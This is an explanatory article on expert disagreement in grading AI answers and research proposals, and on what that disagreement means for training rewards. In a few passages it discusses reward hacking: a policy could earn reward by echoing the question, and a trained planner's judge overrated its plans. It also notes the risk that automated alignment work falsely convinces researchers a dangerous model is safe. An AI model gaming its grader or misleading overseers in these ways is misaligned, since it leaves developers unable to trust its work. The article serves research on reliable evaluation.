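Hiring more raters makes the average grade more stable. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

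reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When a single psychiatrist's ratings have a reliability (r) of 0.27, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.53. It would take nine psychiatrists to exceed 0.75, the threshold for excellent reliability, and 32 for ratings of boundaries. But a stable average is useful only if the developer wants the average.

### An average that matches nobody's judgement

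In interviews after the grading, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether each answer could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it could not, even if it offered little support. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure because the person might close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice suited to one culture can be wrong for another. Because an AI knows so little about a user's circumstances, C gave high grades for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. But A thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

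Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and Psychiatrist C gave 163 of them a 2. In the rubric, a 4 means that the answer states its role clearly and recommends care when needed, while a 2 means that it has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. Averaging the two grades gives a 3, which describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, although neither psychiatrist judged those 163 answers that way.

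Averages can also change which answer wins. Suppose the three psychiatrists gave these overall grades to four answers:

| Answer | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line and little else | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Warm, with one practical next step | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| AI reminder and questions about family and community | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| A little of each | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |

A policy trained on the average would learn to write the fourth answer, which is nobody's first choice. That answer may be a sensible compromise, but the policy would learn it without anyone having decided that it was.

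C's strict standard could also have almost no effect on training. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. If C gives every answer in a group a 2, all the averages fall by the same amount, which makes no difference to GRPO, and the ranking depends only on A's and B's scores.

The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it cannot separate an outlook from the habits of the person who holds it. No psychiatrist graded an answer twice, so the study cannot show how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues also seem to have misread one of their own scales. They say C saw the most danger in the answers, because C gave the highest grades for harm. But a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered the answers the safest.

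### What divides the physicians in HealthBench

For HealthBench, the test with physician-written rubrics, OpenAI also had physicians decide whether models' answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

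The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in grades, so most physicians were about equally strict overall. The criterion explained 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. Only part of this is disagreement, because it includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. It also includes physicians' different reactions to a particular answer and their own inconsistency. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

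Medical specialty, the subject of the conversation and the wording of the criterion did little to predict which cases would divide physicians. Missing information was more useful. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
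| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians readily agree that an answer should state the uncertainty. If a message leaves out the patient's age or medication, physicians have to guess and may guess differently.

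### Do the studies contradict each other?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measure different things. Both report an intraclass correlation, but Jafari and colleagues' 0.27 is the share of variation due to the answers, whereas Borgohain and Mariathas' 2.4% is the share due to the physicians. A rough calculation gives a figure for HealthBench on the same scale as the 0.27. Its physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5%, which gives a reliability of about 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36. That is higher than the psychiatrists' 0.27, but still poor.

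Physicians can differ in stable ways even when the overall effect of the physician is small. Psychiatrists B and C were 1.41 points apart on boundaries but only 0.12 points apart when averaged over all eight qualities. C was stricter than B on some qualities and more lenient on others, so the differences largely cancelled out. Borgohain and Mariathas tested for something similar by allowing for each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. This pattern accounted for about half of the criterion's 15.8%, which suggests that stable differences between physicians explain about 10% of the variance in total, four times the original figure but still a small part.

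The task matters a great deal. HealthBench's physicians checked one stated requirement at a time, while the psychiatrists judged broad qualities such as empathy. Experts agree even more when they judge something they can point to in the text. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, had physicians mark the wrong steps in medical reasoning, and in *SycoEval-EM*, a 2026 study of simulated emergency care, two physicians judged whether a model had given in to a patient's demands. At the other extreme, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 physicians to choose between two reasonable courses of action in 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The measures in this table differ slightly, but on each of them 1 is perfect agreement and a value near 0 means little or none beyond chance:

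| What the experts judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model gave in | *SycoEval-EM* | 0.94 |
| Whether a reasoning step was wrong | Zheng and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer met a criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas, calculated above | 0.36 |
| Eight broad qualities | Jafari and colleagues | 0.27 |
| Which of two reasonable options to choose | Chandak and colleagues | 0.24 |

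The five-point scale is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, clinicians using such scales reached an agreement of 0.43. Converting the psychiatrists' grades to pass or fail would still have left A's 4 and C's 2 in disagreement, unless a 2 counted as a pass.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common any outlook is. HealthBench has many physicians, but only two graded each case, which makes it hard to tell why they disagreed. Chandak and colleagues had 25 physicians judge the same dilemmas. The choices of 11 showed that they clearly gave unequal priority to respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. Fifty choices were too few to rule out equal priorities for the other 14. Differences of outlook therefore also appear in a larger group, although the researchers had designed the dilemmas to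 bring them out.

Missing context probably contributed to the psychiatrists' disagreement too. They graded replies to a single short message from a stranger, and B remarked that each of them might be imagining a different person. But Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas included the relevant facts and the patient's or family's wishes, and in 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. More information can help experts agree about a patient's situation, but they may still disagree about what matters most.

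### Majority votes and training the graders

A developer who trains on expert grades has to decide how to handle disagreement between graders. A majority vote assumes that there is one right answer and that graders make independent mistakes. Under those assumptions, if each of three graders is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If graders disagree because they differ in outlook, the vote only shows which outlook was more common among the people hired. A majority vote also needs more than two graders, since a split between two is a tie. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research by Ali and colleagues showing that how developers handle disagreement can change the trained model's behavior.

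Training graders together, or having them discuss cases until they agree, assumes that they disagree because they misunderstood the rubric or overlooked something. The best evidence for this comes from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), clinicians had little training and a rubric with unclear distinctions, and pairs of them chose different ratings 57% of the time. The developers then revised the rubric, wrote a 30-item form with definitions, and trained six clinicians to use it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on 90 simulated conversations, with pairs of clinicians differing in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%).

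This was not a controlled experiment, because the conversations had also changed. The six clinicians all worked for the company that developed the test, so they may have shared its habits. But the improvement is large, and it concerns suicide risk, one of the topics on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed most.

The new rubric also settled some questions in advance. Under it, a chatbot that doesn't remind users that it is an AI is "suboptimal", with a low potential for harm. A and C could both have applied that rule without changing their minds about whether it was right. The clinicians' agreement therefore shows that they could follow the same standard, but it doesn't show that they would all have chosen it.

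Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would have helped their psychiatrists, and warn that it might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Experiments show that this risk is real, at least for models. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), groups of models agreed more on medical exam questions after consulting one another, but their agreement became a weaker sign that the answer was right. They were unanimously wrong on 8% to 24% of one set of questions. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the disputed parts of a rubric for judging summaries made model judges agree more with each other, but not detectably more with experts.

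### Describing the case better

Adding detail to prompts should reduce disagreement if experts disagree because they fill gaps in the prompts differently. The HealthBench figures suggest that the reduction could be considerable. Missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, but they affect 40% of the labelled cases. If disagreement in those cases fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, the rate for all labelled cases would fall from about 19% to 13%.

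That calculation assumes that the gaps cause the disagreement. That assumption is untested, because Borgohain and Mariathas analysed existing judgements and did not rewrite any prompts. A simple experiment would be to add the missing facts to half of the prompts and have new physicians grade the same answers. The closest evidence comes from coding, where stating a missing requirement helped Zhang and colleagues' model pass the tests.

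Real users leave things out, and a policy trained only on complete prompts would get no practice in asking for what is missing. For incomplete prompts, physicians could instead grade whether the answer includes the right question.

### Keeping the different views

A developer can also keep the grades separate and model each view. This requires stable views, enough grades to learn them, and someone who can decide which view to use for a given user. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start grading. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its work. A general chatbot would have to infer the appropriate outlook from the conversation, which the researchers consider an unsolved problem.

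A simpler approach is to predict how much people will disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts the spread of opinion as well as the average score, and compares it with models trained on majority votes. A developer could use the spread to penalise divisive answers. Suppose one answer gets grades of 4, 4 and 2, and another gets three 3s. The first has the higher average, 3.33 against 3.00, but its standard deviation is 0.94. Subtracting half the standard deviation from each average lowers the first score to 2.86 and leaves the second at 3.00, so the second answer ranks higher. The size of the penalty is a value judgement, and too large a penalty would favour bland answers.

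Disagreement among model judges is not a substitute for disagreement among clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges unanimously called 31 answers appropriate. The more lenient of two clinicians agreed on 84% of them and the stricter one on 74%. A single model also does not reproduce the range of medical opinion. Chandak and colleagues put each of their dilemmas to 12 models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its recommendations did not vary more when physicians were divided. Four of the models gave the patient's autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians. Unusual priorities in a widely used model would affect everyone who consults it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

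### Making the choice openly

The remaining option is to decide what the model should do, write it down, and have experts grade whether answers comply. This assumes somebody has the authority to decide and that experts can apply a policy they might not have chosen. OpenAI does something like this for conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company writes detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, has outside clinicians review them, and uses them to train and test its models.

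Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the resulting version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the written guides had not removed their disagreements. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the guides, because the two models differed in many other ways.

A written policy also makes it easier for a model to do the grading. With the VERA-MH form, GPT-4o's agreement with the majority of clinicians was 0.81, about as high as the clinicians' agreement with each other. But when the majority rating was potentially very harmful, the four model judges that Bentley and colleagues tested missed it 15% to 23% of the time.

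Experts can explain the likely harms of each policy. Jafari and colleagues note that frequent reminders and referrals may stop people from over-relying on a chatbot, but may also drive away people with no other support. Weighing one group's interests against another's requires more than medical judgement. Before settling the rubric, VERA-MH's developers therefore asked for comments from people who had lived with mental illness or suicidal thoughts, as well as from clinicians.

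## Judging research proposals, where there is no reference answer

A physician who grades advice about a fever has usually seen how similar cases turned out. Researchers who compare two research proposals have less evidence, because it may take months to find out which is better, and one of them may never be tried. Developers can't wait that long for each of the many thousands of rewards that training needs, so they have to base the rewards on somebody's judgement of the proposals.

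### Criteria taken from published papers

Successful past research is one source of such judgement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) turned 6,872 machine-learning papers from leading conferences into training tasks. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and described the problem it addressed, leaving out the solution. It also wrote a reference solution and 15 criteria for a valid plan, which Claude Sonnet 4 cut to ten.

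The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, was given only the problem and wrote a plan. An unchanged copy of the same model judged the plan and was also given the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

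Goel and colleagues brought in experts only once, at the end. Twenty-five people, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three experts spent 45 minutes each on every goal, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons, but not on every quality:

| Which plan is better at this? | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
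|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Leading to good results, if carried out | 73.4% |
| Investigating thoroughly | 72.5% |
| Making clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Avoiding needless steps | 36.4% |

The policy had learned to write thorough but complicated plans. Its judge rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less so. After about 120 training steps, the overall scores given by the two models also began to diverge, so the researchers used the policy from step 100.

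The experts were unanimous on 33 goals, choosing the trained model's plan for 31 and the original model's for two. If each expert had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan whatever the goal, we would expect them to agree on the trained model's plan for about 34 goals and on the original's for about three. The experts therefore generally preferred the trained model, but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals it handled better. Ties may have hidden some agreement.

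They rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. Even so, criteria drawn from one paper can favour that paper's approach. For example, one goal was to design a system that rewrites software documentation for language models, and one criterion required the system to decide when to stop by comparing consecutive versions. A plan for a system that stopped once models could use the software might work just as well but would fail this criterion, much as correct programs can fail narrow tests.

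Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% figure is a forecast. The experts also didn't have to decide whether a goal was worth pursuing, because a leading conference had already accepted a paper on it.

### Predicting which proposal researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

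Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements made with strong confidence, but these made up just 65 of 353 comparisons. The final test has 92 pairs, many of which compare proposals for different questions. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

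The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. None of the other models tested did clearly better than chance.

If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. The human estimate is also imprecise, at roughly 68% to 86%, but even its lower end is above the best model's score.

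The models made some of their errors by focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question, which they often did despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 pairs of proposals for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by echoing the question more closely without proposing better research.

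### What 77% agreement means for a reward

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each recognise it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 77% gives a q of about 0.87. About 13% of the labels would be wrong, so a judge that always recognised the better proposal would match only about 87% of them. A model could therefore score above 77%, and could even exceed 87% by learning the tastes of the people who wrote the labels. Some models that saw examples of earlier judgements did rely on which techniques particular researchers liked.

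Random errors at this rate would slow training but not reverse it. The better proposal would earn the reward 87% of the time and the worse one 13%, so J, the difference between the two rates, would be 0.74. If a model judge matched 60% of these labels and its errors were unrelated to the researchers', it would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time, and J would be just under 0.3.

The calculation is too optimistic if researchers make the same mistakes. If most of them overrate fashionable methods, they will agree more often without being right more often, and the policy will learn to propose fashionable work.

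It also covers only clear cases. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, which here would mean proposals written for the same question. Agreement on those proposals, across all confidence levels, was 53% before discussion and 49% after. A developer who kept only the clear pairs would have better labels, but few of them, and none for close decisions.

More discussion would resolve only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, which a colleague can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and experiments could settle many of these. But 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. These disagreements, like the psychiatrists' differences of outlook,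 might persist even if everyone knew how the project would turn out.

### Where models did better than researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a different part of research judgement, the ability to choose experiments and learn from their results. It set eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on one processor. The model or person being tested described experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and returned a score, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

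Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It probably did better than the experts on tasks like these, but eight tasks are too few to say by how much.

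In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

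For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea improved the score while preserving the model's general abilities. But the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can try many methods, which people can then refine, rather than as a direct contest.

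Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results either. People's main contribution was the measurement. Each fault had three to five tests, chosen to cover it in different ways. The gains also appeared on a test the agents never saw, but when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

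Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was designed for. For each question, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' version as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

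The agents handled the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The reviews from the agents' own system never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews are therefore only weak evidence that a model judge could supply a useful reward for research.

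The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also little evidence of how often agents fail. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's co-authors estimated the agents' chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. If that estimate was right, both papers would still be rejected about half the time.

### Does quick scoring explain the difference?

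These results suggest that models do well when they can score an idea quickly and less well when they must judge its worth in advance. The model doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that succeeded in Chen and colleagues' study and those that failed in Kirgis and colleagues'. In *TasteVal*, the same model was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts. But the studies also differed in the length of the projects, the originality required and who judged the results.

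Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to a direct test. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and the scores, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. This fits the explanation, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores, so the test doesn't show whether hiding them would have reduced people's efficiency less.

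Other findings from the study complicate the explanation. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in advance. Compared with simply guessing that the score would stay the same, the best of them closed about half the gap to the lowest error that chance variation allows. Models can therefore judge some things before seeing the result, at least when they know how earlier experiments turned out. But predicting a score is much easier than deciding whether a question deserves months of work.

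Models also showed weak judgement when scores were available. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. On a quickly scored task, the next few experiments can correct a wrong conclusion, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study built whole papers on weak evidence.

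All these studies gave the models a question or a goal. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own. AI reviewers gave the resulting papers low ratings for novelty and generality, though nobody had compared these reviewers' ratings with human decisions.

### Rewarding the eventual result

A developer could avoid judging plans in advance by carrying them out and rewarding the results. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, a GRPO group of eight projects could cost up to $24,000 in model usage. A training step as large as R1-Zero's, with 512 answers, could cost about $1.5 million, and R1-Zero's training took thousands of steps.

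One result is weak evidence of a plan's quality, because good research often fails. Suppose a strong plan succeeds 30% of the time and a weak one 10%. If a developer tries each once, both succeed or both fail in 66% of cases, which gives no reason to prefer either. Only the strong plan succeeds in 27% of cases, and only the weak one in 7%, so when the results differ, the weak plan is the one that succeeds about a fifth of the time. When one plan is clearly better, a researcher who identifies it 87% of the time would give a more reliable label within minutes.

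Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. Kirgis and colleagues recall that two NeurIPS committees reviewing the same finished papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Citations are another measure, but they take time to accumulate and may reflect a paper's popularity more than its value. *TastyBench* tested in 2025 whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models did badly, and the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure.

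Some safety research, such as a study of whether a future model will be safe, may be proved wrong only after developers have relied on it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that using AI agents to automate such work could convince researchers that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to mislead them. If the experts who reward the work miss an error, training will reinforce it, and no test score will reveal it in time.
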